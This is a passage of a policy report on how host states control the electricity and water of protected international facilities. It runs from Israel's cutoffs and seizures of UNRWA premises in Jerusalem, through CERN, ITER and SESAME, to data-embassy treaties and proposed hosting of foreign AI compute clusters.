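| Jordan Valley school | Supplied by the Israeli company | Lost its grid electricity | No seizure reported |

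Israel had ordered six UNRWA schools in East Jerusalem to close in May 2025, eight months before the disconnections, and the pupils lost their schools because of those orders. The state says the closures affected 763 pupils, that the city's school system took 617 of them, and that officials found places elsewhere for the rest. The petitioners who challenged the laws in court put the number of pupils at 783.

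The Old City health centre closed because police officers entered it and ordered it to close. It had provided more than 24,000 treatments in 2025, according to Adalah. An agency spokesman said in UN News' *East Jerusalem* that most of the centre's patients had no other access to primary care. If the police had let the order lapse after 30 days, staff would have returned to a building with no electricity or running water, so the cuts could have made the temporary closure a lasting one.

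On 20 January, officials from the Israel Land Authority came to the headquarters with bulldozers and a police escort. A fire broke out there a few days later, and UN Geneva's *A new blow for UNRWA* (2026) reported it as deliberate. Hardly anything left on the site needed water by 4 February, when Cohen went to see Hagihon's workers shut it off, as Arab News' *Israel cuts off water and electricity to UNRWA in Jerusalem* (2026) describes.

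The demolition destroyed UNRWA's central pharmacy. The agency had to look for other places to store medicines, which was difficult and expensive, according to the Danish report. The ban on contact had also made medicines harder to import, and some ran out. A patient in the West Bank could therefore go without prescribed medicine even if the local clinic had never lost power.

The cuts themselves probably did the most harm at the Shu'fat health centre. In a statement published by the UN in January, Roland Friedrich, who directs UNRWA's work in the West Bank, wrote that it was "not possible to operate humanitarian services without electricity and water". Even there, the effects of the cuts are hard to separate from those of the wider ban. Friedrich later said that 20,000 patients had less access to health care because Israel had closed the Shu'fat sites, but he did not say how much the loss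 of power contributed.

### Workarounds

UNRWA's main response, which it was arranging in mid-January, was to transfer staff and patients from the threatened clinics to its nearest health points in the Jerusalem area. The two clinics had been receiving between 120 and 150 patients a day, according to Al-Quds. This preserves some care without any electricity from the host, but patients must be able to travel. Shu'fat lies inside Jerusalem's municipal boundary but on the far side of Israel's separation barrier. Press TV's *UNRWA clinic shutdown intensifies healthcare challenges for 140,000 Palestinians in al-Quds* (2026) was still reporting on the consequences of a clinic's closure there on 28 November. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster and hostile to Israel, so the figure in its headline deserves caution.

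The Kalandia Training Centre coped best with the supply ban, which did not close it. The electricity company had warned the centre, and the state's list of disconnected properties included a training centre. But when Israel seized the centre seven months later, the UN said that 340 young people would immediately lose their education. Either the centre had found another source of power, perhaps a generator, or the disconnection was less complete than the state told the court.

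### The seizures of August 2026

Earlier hosts had cut off supplies to get what they wanted without entering. Israel cut off supplies and also entered. In August, people working with the Jerusalem municipality entered UNRWA's school compound, health centre and community office in Shu'fat. UNRWA said they broke the locks. In The Jerusalem Post's *UNRWA accuses Jerusalem of seizing Shuafat facilities amid property dispute*, the municipality replied that the buildings were private property, that their owners had signed an agreement with the city, and that UNRWA had occupied them without paying. The city planned to open schools there. Friedrich replied that only part of the land was private and that UNRWA had a right to use it.

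If the municipality is right about the owners, UNRWA may owe them money, but unpaid rent does not end the inviolability of the premises.

On 25 August Israel seized the Kalandia Training Centre. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Israel would not allow an organisation "whose employees were involved in terrorism" to operate on its territory. The UN's acting coordinator for the peace process, Ramiz Alakbarov, called the seizure unlawful and demanded that Israel withdraw. i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026) reports both statements. A senior UNRWA official described the centre as the agency's last major facility in Jerusalem, according to Middle East Monitor's *Israel seized refugee agency’s last major facility in Jerusalem* (2026).

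The disconnections made the buildings harder to use, but closure orders, bulldozing and seizures forced UNRWA out of most of them. The agency still works elsewhere in the West Bank, where it had 96 schools and about 48,000 pupils in the first half of 2026.

### The challenge in Israel's Supreme Court

Ten Palestinian refugees and the Israeli rights groups Adalah and Gisha challenged the October 2024 laws in January 2025. On 20 January 2026, while the notice periods were running and the headquarters was being demolished, they asked the Supreme Court to suspend the new amendment. They argued that nothing would be left to save by the time the judges decided the case.

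The Court refused the request on 29 January, the day after the electricity company disconnected the buildings. According to Adalah's *Shaher Alqam v. The Knesset et al*, the request fell outside the case because the amendment was newer than the petition. The petitioners filed an amended petition in February, but the first hearing was not until 3 August.

The judges concentrated on whether anyone had proved a personal loss. Justice Ofer Grosskopf asked for an updated affidavit from one person whose services had worsened since the laws took effect. The petitioners' lawyer, Suhad Bishara, mentioned a chronically ill man from Shu'fat who no longer received his medicine, but she had no new affidavit from him. Justice Gila Canfy-Steinitz asked whether residents had a right to services from UNRWA in particular if the state or someone else could provide them. Grosskopf suggested that the petitioners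 withdraw, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

The petitioners withdrew their case, and Israel's Supreme Court never ruled on whether the supply ban was lawful. According to Adalah's *Israeli Supreme Court Petition Against Anti-UNRWA Laws Withdrawn* (2026), they preferred no ruling to one that would endorse the laws, and they kept the right to return to court.

UNRWA itself was not a petitioner. Grosskopf accepted that the agency's ability to work had clearly declined, but said it was not before the Court claiming rights of its own. Nobody in the case could therefore bring the simplest complaint, that a building had no electricity. The residents had to prove what the cuts had done to them, which is harder. UNRWA's absence is understandable, because it holds that Israeli law does not apply in East Jerusalem at all, and asking for protection under that law would have been hard to reconcile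 with this position.

### Israel's case

Israel's first justification is security. In its March 2026 filing, it claimed that at least 1,462 UNRWA employees in Gaza belonged to Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad or other armed groups, and that soldiers had found militant infrastructure in or beside dozens of the agency's facilities. Israel had earlier accused 12 employees of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attack, and Lazzarini dismissed nine of them. Boaz Bismuth, who chaired the Knesset committee responsible for the amendment, called UNRWA "an arm of Hamas".

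The evidence for the broader accusation is disputed. A 2024 review for the UN led by Catherine Colonna, a former French foreign minister, found that UNRWA had robust procedures for staying neutral and that Israel had not publicly given evidence for its claim about large numbers of staff. The International Court of Justice also found no evidence that the agency lacked neutrality. Anne Herzberg of NGO Monitor, an Israeli group critical of many aid organisations, objected that the Court had relied on the UN's own review and had not properly examined the allegations.

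Even if Israel is right about the 1,462 staff it accused, its response doesn't fit the accusation very well. Those staff were in Gaza, but the electricity cuts affected clinics and classrooms in Jerusalem. Israel answers that it need not host any part of an organisation it considers hostile.

Israel also invokes its sovereignty, arguing that international law does not oblige it to let UNRWA work on its territory or to cooperate with the agency wherever it operates. The first claim would be strong on undisputed Israeli territory, since a host state may withdraw its consent to a UN body's presence if it negotiates the departure in good faith.

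### The UN's case

The UN denies that Israel has the right to close UNRWA's premises in East Jerusalem. If the area is occupied, Israel has an occupying power's duties to the people who live there and is not simply a host that has withdrawn its consent. The International Court of Justice advised on 22 October 2025 that these duties include facilitating UNRWA's relief work. The Court accepted that Israel may in principle choose which humanitarian organisations it uses to meet its obligations. But it also held that nobody could replace UNRWA "on short notice and without a proper transition plan", according to The Jerusalem Post, and two weeks' notice from a water company does not amount to such a plan.

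The UN's other argument is based on the General Convention. It would hold even if Israel were right about sovereignty, because the convention also applies on a member state's own territory. The convention's ban on interference expressly covers "legislative action". Two days after the vote, the UN (2025) said that the convention still applied to UNRWA and that Israel must repeal the law.

Demolishing a UN building or seizing a training centre is plainly interference with UN property. It is harder to show that a supply ban is also interference, although the UN has a stronger case than it would after an ordinary power cut, because the Knesset named the agency and left it no lawful supplier. The UN's strongest claim to electricity and water rests on Israel's duties as an occupier, so it depends on whether East Jerusalem is occupied territory.

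The amendment also removed UNRWA from the Israeli legislation that gives effect to the General Convention. Israel is still bound by the treaty under international law, but Israeli judges and utilities now have a domestic statute that conflicts with it. The Court's October 2025 opinion is advisory, so it does not itself bind Israel. Under section 30 of the convention, however, the UN can ask the Court for an opinion on a dispute about the convention, and both sides must accept that opinion as decisive.

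## From 1954 to the 2020s: international laboratories on national grids

Of the protected facilities, physics laboratories have the electricity demand closest to an AI cluster's. One of them is CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954. CERN, the ITER fusion project in southern France and SESAME, an X-ray source in Jordan, all depend on their hosts' grids, but there is no known case of a host using electricity to put pressure on any of them.

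### CERN's treaties leave out electricity

The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) requires Swiss officials to get the Director-General's express consent before entering CERN's premises. It also makes CERN's property immune from requisition, seizure and any other interference by a public authority. But it has no public-services clause, although the United States had given the UN one eight years earlier. The agreement deals with utilities only in a provision that CERN will not claim exemption from charges that merely pay for public services.

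In 1965 CERN arranged to expand across the border onto 40 hectares in France. France undertook to protect the site and keep order there, according to Monteil's report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères* (1966). A revised agreement in 1972 prepared for a much larger accelerator. That agreement limited inviolability to buildings, fenced land and underground installations, according to Taittinger's report of the same title (1972). Neither senator mentioned a French promise to supply electricity, though CERN now gets nearly all its electricity from France.

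Both hosts reserved the right to protect their own security. Switzerland can end its agreement with two years' notice if talks on revising it fail, and the 1965 French agreement had the same notice period. CERN could not move a 27-kilometre underground accelerator in two years, although that is much longer than the two weeks UNRWA had in Jerusalem.

CERN has two protections that the UN lacks in New York. Switzerland and CERN agreed to set up a three-member tribunal as soon as their agreement took effect, so that disputes would not be delayed while each side named an arbitrator. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), CERN's Director-General can also, in an emergency, ask police from one host country to protect the part of the site in the other.

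### A large supply from France and a small one from Switzerland

*Energy activities at CERN* (Sapountzoglou, 2025) reports that CERN used an average of 1,196 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year over its last two periods of accelerator operation. This equals a steady draw of about 137 megawatts (MW). Physics World reported in 2022 that demand reaches about 185 MW when all the accelerators are running, which is about a fifth of the computing capacity of the Colossus 2 AI cluster.

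More than half of CERN's electricity goes to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its biggest accelerator, and less than a tenth to general site infrastructure. CERN set itself a ceiling of 1,320 GWh a year for the run that began in 2022, and 1,500 GWh a year for the next one, which will use an upgraded collider.

Normally, all of this electricity comes from France, at 400 kilovolts. CERN receives it at its own substation, which *Major Refit for CERN's 400 kV Substation* (2001) describes as one of only five privately owned substations of that voltage in France. But the power first passes through Bois-Tollot, a French substation 300 metres away, where engineers could disconnect CERN.

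According to the CERN engineer Duval (2012), the French connection can supply more than 300 MW and the Swiss one at most 60 MW, which is less than a third of CERN's peak demand. If the French supply fails, the Swiss one can keep general services and safety systems running, but not the accelerators. CERN also has to maintain the equipment that switches between the two, and during a renovation that began in September 2019 it suspended the Swiss connection. CERN acknowledged that this left its general network more exposed to temporary power cuts.

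CERN's main electricity supplier is Électricité de France (EDF), which the French state owns. The government could therefore influence CERN's supply as both shareholder and regulator. In 2022 CERN bought 70–75% of its electricity at a regulated French tariff for power from existing nuclear plants. French law had set the tariff to expire at the end of 2025. Energy takes up 5–10% of CERN's budget in years when the accelerators run, so a French government decision on electricity prices can affect how much research CERN can afford.

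CERN has signed 15-year contracts to buy electricity from three solar projects in France. Once all three are working, they should supply about 140 GWh a year, roughly a tenth of what CERN uses in a year of operation. CERN did not plan to put the panels on its own site because they need an area equal to about 40% of its fenced land. The contracts may protect CERN from some price rises, but the electricity still has to cross the French grid.

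### CERN's deal with EDF in 2022

In 2022 Russia reduced gas deliveries to Europe while many French nuclear reactors were closed for repairs. The French government launched a plan to cut the country's energy use by 10% over the next few years, and CERN began working out with EDF how it could help prevent winter blackouts. "Our concern is really grid stability," a CERN official told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Swissinfo's *CERN drafts plans to idle accelerators due to Europe’s energy crunch*.

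By 20 September CERN had drafted several configurations for running on less power. Its internal slides, *Preparation electrical blackout* (2022), assumed that EDF would ask for load shedding by 21:30 the evening before. Stopping the LHC while the other accelerators kept running would free 30–40 MW almost at once. This is far less than the roughly 100 MW that the LHC's infrastructure needs in full operation, presumably because the refrigeration that keeps its magnets cold has to stay on. A facility that can pause its work may therefore still need much of its usual supply.

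CERN and EDF signed a more generous arrangement on 2 November. CERN explained to its staff what would happen at each level of shortage:

| Situation | Warning | What CERN would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EDF asks for a reduction | Two days | Cut the accelerators' demand for 3–6 hours, at most once a day and normally no more than three times a week |
| The French supply fails | Little or none | Switch automatically to the Swiss supply and stop the accelerators |
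| Both supplies fail | Little or none | Run safety systems, the control centre and part of the data centre on diesel for up to two days, or longer with deliveries |

The agreement allowed EDF to ask for power reductions, but CERN promised only to "endeavour to accept" them. CERN's own operators would make the cuts from its control centre so that they could shut equipment down in a safe order, which they could not do if a grid engineer opened a breaker. The agreement covered only the weeks before the winter stop, enough time for about 11 requests.

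CERN's larger savings came from changing its calendar. It stops the accelerators for maintenance every winter, and in 2022 it brought the stop forward by two weeks to 28 November. CERN estimated that this saved about 35 GWh, which is an average of about 100 MW over the two weeks. Bello's *Taking measures to save energy* reports that CERN planned to run the accelerators 20% less in 2023 and to stop them for 19 weeks, starting at the end of October. CERN also turned on the heating a month late in 2022 to save gas.

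CERN (2022) presented these measures as social responsibility, but very high prices would have given it reason to shorten the 2023 run even if nobody in France had worried about blackouts. France got through the winter without rotating power cuts, so the plan for losing both supplies remained untested.

### ITER: megawatts in a treaty

ITER is a nuclear fusion experiment under construction at Cadarache in southern France. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. They dealt with electricity in far more detail than CERN's founders had. An annex to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires the host to provide the site and its connections at its own expense:

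| What the host provides | Wording | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity in bursts | "power supplies able to provide up to 500 MW for pulsed loads" | Whether power will be available during a shortage |
| Steady electricity | "120 MW continuous electrical power without interruption because of connection maintenance" | Interruptions for any other reason |
| Cooling water | Enough to "dissipate on average 450 MW (thermal) energy" | Shortfalls that leave the average intact |
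| Water, electricity, drainage and alarms | "Main services to be supplied to the site boundary" | Quantities |
| Roads from the port of Marseille | Access "for the maximum size and weights of equipment" | Closures by police |

The machine's magnets and heating systems draw power in bursts, while its pumps and refrigeration run continuously, so its electricity demand is given as two figures. The largest burst would be more than two and a half times CERN's peak demand.

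The figures make the host's duty easier to check than the one the United States owes the UN under section 17. If the host built a connection that could carry only 80 MW, it would plainly break the agreement. But the two clauses with figures in megawatts are about equipment, so an intact line that carries no power during a national shortage arguably satisfies them. ITER would do better to rely on the more general duty to supply electricity to the boundary. The host must also provide "utility services and supplies", free or at proven cost. The annex does not give ITER essential-agency priority.

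France is the host state, but the agreement makes Euratom the "host party", so Euratom rather than France must support the site. According to ITER, the European Commission appointed the CEA, France's atomic energy agency, to act for Euratom. The CEA and ITER settled the details in 2009 in a 16-page contract that covers water and electricity. ITER's *Working together as good neighbours* compares the two organizations to a landlord and a tenant. If the French government cut off the power, ITER could complain to Euratom under the main agreement, and Euratom would have to persuade France to restore it.

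*Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) contains ITER's headquarters agreement with France, which makes ITER's buildings inviolable but has no clause on electricity or water. French authorities can order ITER to suspend operations in an emergency if it has broken French rules, such as those on nuclear safety or environmental protection, and the two sides haven't found a solution by a set deadline. If the danger is serious and imminent, they can order the suspension immediately. The agreement also provides for five to ten nuclear safety inspections a year and treats the Director-General as having already consented to them.

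ITER can take France to arbitration under the headquarters agreement, but that agreement contains no duty to supply. The duty is in the main agreement, under which disputes go to consultation and then to mediation. Mediation can take up to 90 days from the request, even if the facility has no power, and may end in only a recommendation. Arbitration follows only if both sides agree to it.

The ITER agreement commits its host for longer than either of CERN's hosts agreed to. It lasts an initial 35 years, and Euratom, as host, is the only party that can't withdraw early. The others have been free to leave since the agreement's tenth year.

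France has built the connection. According to ITER's *The Project*, it paid for the switchyard and for extending the 400-kilovolt line to the site, and the switchyard has been live since June 2012. RTE, the French grid operator, still runs the switchyard, so the host controls the equipment that could disconnect ITER. The construction site had earlier relied on a 15 MW supply from the CEA. Fusion for Energy's *ITER is connected to the grid* describes how a direct connection of 75 megavolt-amperes, which can deliver up to 75 MW, replaced that supply. ITER will need the full power listed in the annex only when the machine runs.

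### SESAME: a solar plant that pays the bill

SESAME, near Amman, produces intense X-rays for research in fields from medicine to archaeology. Its members have included Iran, Israel and the Palestinian Authority. High prices have been the main threat to its electricity supply. In 2018 it budgeted more than $2 million for power, according to Nature Middle East (2019). "We were running out of money!" said Ercan Alp, who chaired its science advisory committee, adding that Jordan had one of the world's highest electricity tariffs.

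In February 2019 SESAME opened a 6.48 MW solar plant 30 kilometres away. This was enough to meet its needs for several years, according to CERN Courier's *SESAME synchrotron goes all-solar* (2019). The Jordan Electric Power Company carries the plant's output over the public grid, a service called wheeling, and credits it to SESAME, according to the European Physical Society's *SESAME becomes the world’s first large accelerator complex to be fully powered* (2019). The laboratory is "fully powered" by the sun only in the sense that the panels produce as much electricity over a period as it uses. After dark, its power comes from whatever plants are supplying Jordan.

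The solar plant therefore allows SESAME to pay its electricity bill, but the laboratory still depends on the national grid. If the power company opened the breaker at the laboratory, the accelerator would stop even at noon, because no separate line connects it to the panels. Jordan could also make the bill unaffordable again by raising the charge for using the grid or changing how the credits work.

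### Why these hosts kept the power on

France, Switzerland and Jordan are members of the laboratories they host, so they would share the loss from a cut-off. Monteil reported that France was paying about 20% of CERN's costs in 1966. At that share, an extra charge of €10 million on CERN's electricity would cost the French treasury €2 million, and a stoppage would leave French physicists without their experiments. Membership alone does not prevent a cut-off. Eritrea and Israel were members of the UN when they cut off its supplies, and neither government wanted the work in question to continue.

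The laboratories also bring prestige and jobs. France agreed to provide 411 hectares for CERN's expansion in the 1970s, and Taittinger recalled a colleague's prediction that it would bring work and industry to the Jura region. In July 2026 the head of the Marseille region's chamber of commerce helped open a meeting for companies about contracts at ITER, according to Agence ITER France's *Plénière d’ouverture* (2026). Local politicians whose regions might lose this business have a reason to defend the facility. If a facility is contested, politicians probably have a reason to act against it. Israel's energy minister went to watch workers cut off UNRWA's water, which suggests that he expected voters to approve.

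A commercial contract gives the supplier an interest in the facility too. EDF earns money from CERN and usually pays it a bonus for forecasting its consumption accurately, which helps EDF plan. When power was short in 2022, their engineers already knew each other and had good data on how much each accelerator used. A contested facility could sign a similar contract to help it through shortages, but would lose the benefit if the host's parliament banned the supply, as Israel's did.

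Two days' notice was valuable to CERN because it could pause its work. Its operators shut down the accelerators every winter and know how to restart them, and losing an evening of collisions endangers nobody, whereas a clinic can't put off its patients. CERN's reductions also gave France the extra spare power it needed at peak times. Eritrea's quarrel was about territory, so an offer to use less diesel would not have satisfied it.

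A contested facility might still be able to pause its work, since that depends on the kind of work it does. Pausing would limit the damage from a short power cut. But a hostile host need not restore the power after six hours, and it may feel freer to cut the supply if it can say that nobody will be hurt. The facility could more easily lose advance notice of cuts, because that depends on the host wanting it to cope.

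CERN's small share of French electricity demand also made cooperation easier. Its peak is about 0.2% of France's demand on a cold winter evening, which is usually more than 80,000 MW. A 1,000 MW AI cluster would take more than 1% of that demand in France, and nearly a quarter of peak demand in Jordan, which is a little over 4,000 MW. Even a host that owned part of the cluster would struggle to spare such a large share in a shortage.

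None of the three laboratories has had a serious political dispute with its host, so it is hard to tell which of these reasons matters most. ITER has come closest, because Russia remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, while France was arming Ukraine. France did not use the site's electricity supply against Russia, but doing so would have delayed a project that France had spent years and a great deal of money trying to host.

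## 2017–2026: hosting agreements for foreign data centres

In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first agreement for a data embassy, a data centre in one country that holds another state's data and is protected by agreement with the host. The agreement left out electricity, unlike the ITER agreement of 2006, which set out the host's electricity duties in megawatts. The text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament.

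Estonia runs much of its government online, and in 2007 cyberattacks knocked out banks, newspapers and official websites. The government wanted a copy of its essential records outside the country. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) lists the land, population and business registers among the records Estonia now keeps at Betzdorf in Luxembourg. Luxembourg already hosted data centres for international organisations but had never hosted one for a foreign state. The two governments wrote in the preamble to their agreement that the Vienna Convention was "not sufficient" for hosting data, so they drew up their own rules in its spirit.

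### The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement, article by article

| Subject | What the agreement provides |
| --- | --- |
| Condition of the premises (article 2) | Luxembourg provides them "in full working condition", for an agreed rent |
| Inviolability (article 3) | No official may enter without Estonia's approval, which the agreement presumes in a fire or similar emergency |
| Security (article 4) | Protection against intrusion and damage, at the level Luxembourg gives itself |
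| Equipment (article 5) | Immunity from every form of legal process |
| Data and communications (article 6) | The data count as Estonian state archives; no censorship or restriction of communications |
| Interruptions (article 6) | The same priority as embassies, for communications only |
| Disputes (article 8) | Binding arbitration |
| Termination (article 10) | Either side may leave with 24 months' notice |
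| Electricity, water and cooling | Not mentioned |

Luxembourg's government told parliament that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that nobody working there gets personal immunity. The agreement protects a room and its contents. It defines the premises as a "dedicated data centre space", which in a shared building would normally exclude the transformers, generators and chillers that serve every tenant. Luxembourg's officials could therefore switch off the power from elsewhere in the building without entering the inviolable space.

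Estonia's best argument against a supply cut-off would come from article 2. Luxembourg must provide the premises in full working condition "for the purpose of hosting Estonian data and information systems", which requires electricity. Luxembourg could answer that "provided" refers only to the day it handed over the room. Estonia's reading is stronger, because Luxembourg is its landlord as well as its host, and a landlord who rents out a data centre normally has to keep it running. But the details are in a separate lease, which the government said would set out each side's obligations, so Estonia's electricity supply depends mostly on that lease rather than on the treaty that establishes its inviolability.

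The rules on communications are much stricter. Article 6 bans restrictions "of any kind", so Luxembourg would break it by disabling the data link. If *force majeure*, which the agreement defines as an unforeseeable event outside both parties' control, interrupts communications, the data centre gets the same priority as embassies. This priority does not apply to interruptions that the host causes. Estonia might argue that cutting the power also restricts communications, because servers without electricity can't send messages. Luxembourg would reply that the article protects messages from interference but does not require Luxembourg to power the servers that send them.

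The arbitration clause in the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg prevents the host from stalling by refusing to name an arbitrator, which is possible under the UN's agreement with the United States. Estonia and Luxembourg each have two months to appoint an arbitrator. If the tribunal is still incomplete three months after the request, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint the missing arbitrators. The agreement has no rule that keeps services running in the meantime, so the host could still leave the servers without power for those three months.

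Article 10 also covers the emergency for which Estonia built the data centre. If the agreement ends and Luxembourg can't identify Estonia's authorised representative, perhaps because another country has occupied Estonia, Luxembourg must guard the data and equipment as it would its own archives and may hand them over only to a legal representative of Estonia.

The agreement's lack of terms on electricity probably mattered little to either government in 2017. The server room in Luxembourg holds copies of Estonia's registers, so the originals would keep working in Estonia if Luxembourg cut the power. Estonia would suffer serious harm only if it lost its own systems at the same time. Both countries also belong to the EU and NATO, and a room of servers uses little electricity.

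### Monaco's version

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021, reproduced in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022). Monaco wanted a site at least 150 kilometres away because it covers only about two square kilometres, and a single disaster could destroy all its data centres. Luxembourg again promised premises in perfect working order and left the duties of landlord and tenant to a lease. The Luxembourg government's commentary on the main protections covers the premises, equipment, data and communications, but not electricity.

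The negotiators made two useful changes. Luxembourg may not obstruct Monaco's authorised staff on their way to the premises, as Honduras obstructed the staff of Brazil's embassy. Luxembourg must also give six months' notice before it sells the premises or changes who manages them, except in an emergency. That would give Monaco time to object or move its data before a new company took over the building's power supply.

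Monaco's data centre belongs to Luxconnect, a company majority-owned by the Luxembourg state. This makes it harder for Luxembourg to blame a private firm for a cut-off. The building meets the industry's Tier IV standard, so it should keep running if any single piece of equipment, such as a transformer, fails. The standard does not protect Monaco's servers from a deliberate cut-off, because Luxconnect also controls the backup equipment.

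### From backups to AI computing

Governments and companies have since extended the idea from storing data to running AI. *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), published by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, describes four levels. At the first, a state keeps a backup abroad. At the second, it can restart its systems from there. At the third, it can continue providing public services when its normal administration has broken down. At the fourth, it uses foreign computing power for AI that it could not run at home. The institute calls arrangements above the first level "digital embassies" and considers them much less tested than backups.

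A power cut does far more damage at the highest level. A government that loses a backup still has the original, but a government that runs its AI work on a cluster abroad, with no equivalent of its own, loses the ability to do that work as soon as the electricity fails.

Bahrain acted first, with Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018, which lets foreign customers keep data in Bahraini cloud centres under their own country's law. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) calls Bahrain the only country to have passed such a law. Because the protection rests on a domestic statute, Bahrain can repeal it on its own. A customer who relied on the statute alone would then have no treaty to invoke, whereas the General Convention still bound Israel after its parliament removed UNRWA's protection under Israeli law.

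The Bahraini law determines whose courts can order the disclosure of a customer's data, which is not the issue in a power cut. A customer whose servers lose power would normally have to complain to the cloud company under its contract, and the company would have to complain to the electricity supplier.

### Saudi Arabia's draft law

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, CST, asked for comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law. It offers three kinds of data centre, which it calls hubs:

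| Type | Who runs it | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own use | A bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Extended hub | An operator that a foreign government vouches for | A bilateral agreement, plus one with the operator |
| Virtual hub | A Saudi-registered company serving foreign customers | The statute and an official approval |

A foreign government gets the broadest immunities from a private hub. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, these could cover its staff, premises, communications, data and equipment, and the bilateral agreement would set their limits. These immunities are broader than those in Estonia's agreement, which gives no immunity to people.

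The draft also goes further on supply than either Luxembourg agreement. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists protection and "necessary resources" among what the kingdom would provide to private hubs. O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, explains that Saudi Arabia would promise in bilateral agreements to safeguard connectivity and resources. An AI cluster needs electricity, so a guest could argue that "resources" includes it. But a careful negotiator would want the bilateral agreement to name electricity and specify the number of megawatts and what happens in a shortage. In a virtual hub, the customer would more likely depend on its contract with the Saudi company.

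Saudi Arabia's draft would also give the Council of Ministers a broad right to terminate any agreement in order to protect the kingdom's "safety, national security, and sovereignty", as quoted in Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. The Council could also terminate an agreement if diplomatic relations ended, which is when a guest would most need the agreement's protection. Embassy premises, by contrast, keep their protection after relations break down.

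After termination, customers of virtual hubs would keep their protection for a 120-day transitional period, while private and extended hubs would keep theirs for the period set in their bilateral agreements. Estonia, by comparison, has two years to move a roomful of servers. A virtual hub customer can copy a great deal of data in 120 days, but it would struggle to find another site with a large grid connection and move a cluster there.

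The draft is not yet law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated legal guide, says it "has not been enacted to date". Nighat still called it a draft in late August 2026, and no one has publicly reported its adoption since.

Companies are already planning commercial projects in Saudi Arabia that do not depend on anyone getting embassy-style protection. In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported a plan to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips there within five years. They would draw 500 MW, as much as ITER's largest bursts, but almost continuously. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the American cloud company, and the Saudi state-owned company Humain plan to make up to 50 MW available in the country's first "AI Zone" by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

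### Abu Dhabi's offer and the UAE campus

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, markets digital embassies as a way for governments to keep data and AI systems hosted abroad under their own law. It can promise customers electricity, encryption and separate machines, but it can't stop the Emirati police from entering a building or an Emirati court from seizing a server, because only the state can grant immunity from its own officers. A government that wanted protection like Estonia's would still need a treaty with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), or at least an Emirati statute. India has been exploring an arrangement with the UAE, according to Nighat.

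In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that might host foreign data centres. Its planned capacity is 5,000 MW, about 27 times CERN's peak demand and several times Luxembourg's electricity use. The first large project there, Stargate UAE, has a planned capacity of 1,000 MW, and OpenAI is one of its partners. The two governments presented the campus as a way to bring investment to the UAE and American computing to the region. They have published no treaty that makes the site inviolable or obliges the UAE to keep it powered.

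If the UAE later signed a data-embassy treaty with a foreign government for two halls on this campus, Emirati officials would have to stay out of them, but the halls would still share a grid connection and cooling plant with the rest of the site. The treaty would need to cover that equipment too, or at least specify who may operate it and when.

| Arrangement | What the protection rests on | Who owes the electricity |
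| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia and Monaco in Luxembourg | Treaties | Luxembourg, as a landlord that must provide working premises |
| Bahrain's 2018 law | A statute that Bahrain can repeal | Normally the cloud company, under its contract |
| Saudi private hub (draft) | A bilateral agreement under a future statute | Saudi Arabia, if the agreement treats electricity as a necessary resource |
| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | A future statute and an official approval | Probably the service provider, under its contract |
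| G42's digital embassies | A contract, unless the UAE adds a treaty or statute | G42, as far as its contract says so |
| UAE campus | Commercial agreements; no published treaty on its premises | Commercial suppliers |

### The case for digital embassies

Supporters of digital embassies point out that most countries can't afford to build all the AI infrastructure they need. The Tony Blair Institute argues that these countries will depend on foreign computers anyway, so they should settle the terms before a crisis. An ordinary cloud customer has a contract with a company, while a digital embassy would also give a government commitments from the host state. Several governments could make a large cluster worth building by pooling their demand in one host country.

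The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, adds that a government could rent capacity as its needs grow instead of paying for a large data centre that it might not fill. The paper doesn't favour one legal form over the others. It says that treaties offer strong inviolability and that host statutes are faster because they don't require a separate negotiation with every guest.

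Hosts have an incentive to keep foreign data centres running, because a country that sells itself as neutral ground for other governments' data would lose customers if it cut one off. Eritrea had no such business to protect when it stopped the UN's diesel. The incentive would be weaker in a serious security crisis, when a government might accept the loss, and Saudi Arabia's draft reserves the right to cut off a data centre in that situation.

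Both papers propose terms relevant to supply. The World Economic Forum wants operators to test their plans for energy disruptions, and it suggests "clear, time-bound protections" so that surges in the host's own demand don't displace its guests. This could mean protection from load shedding or, equally, a bar on the host taking over the guest's share of the chips. The Tony Blair Institute wants agreements to define the host's duties on continuity and non-interference and each side's responsibilities during a disruption. It also wants governments to rehearse for sanctions and economic coercion, and to check everything a system needs to keep running.

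These proposals would improve on the Luxembourg agreements, but neither paper includes a draft electricity clause. A guest would still have to negotiate how many megawatts it gets, whether it has the essential-agency priority that the UN has in New York, and whether the power stays on while arbitrators hear a dispute.

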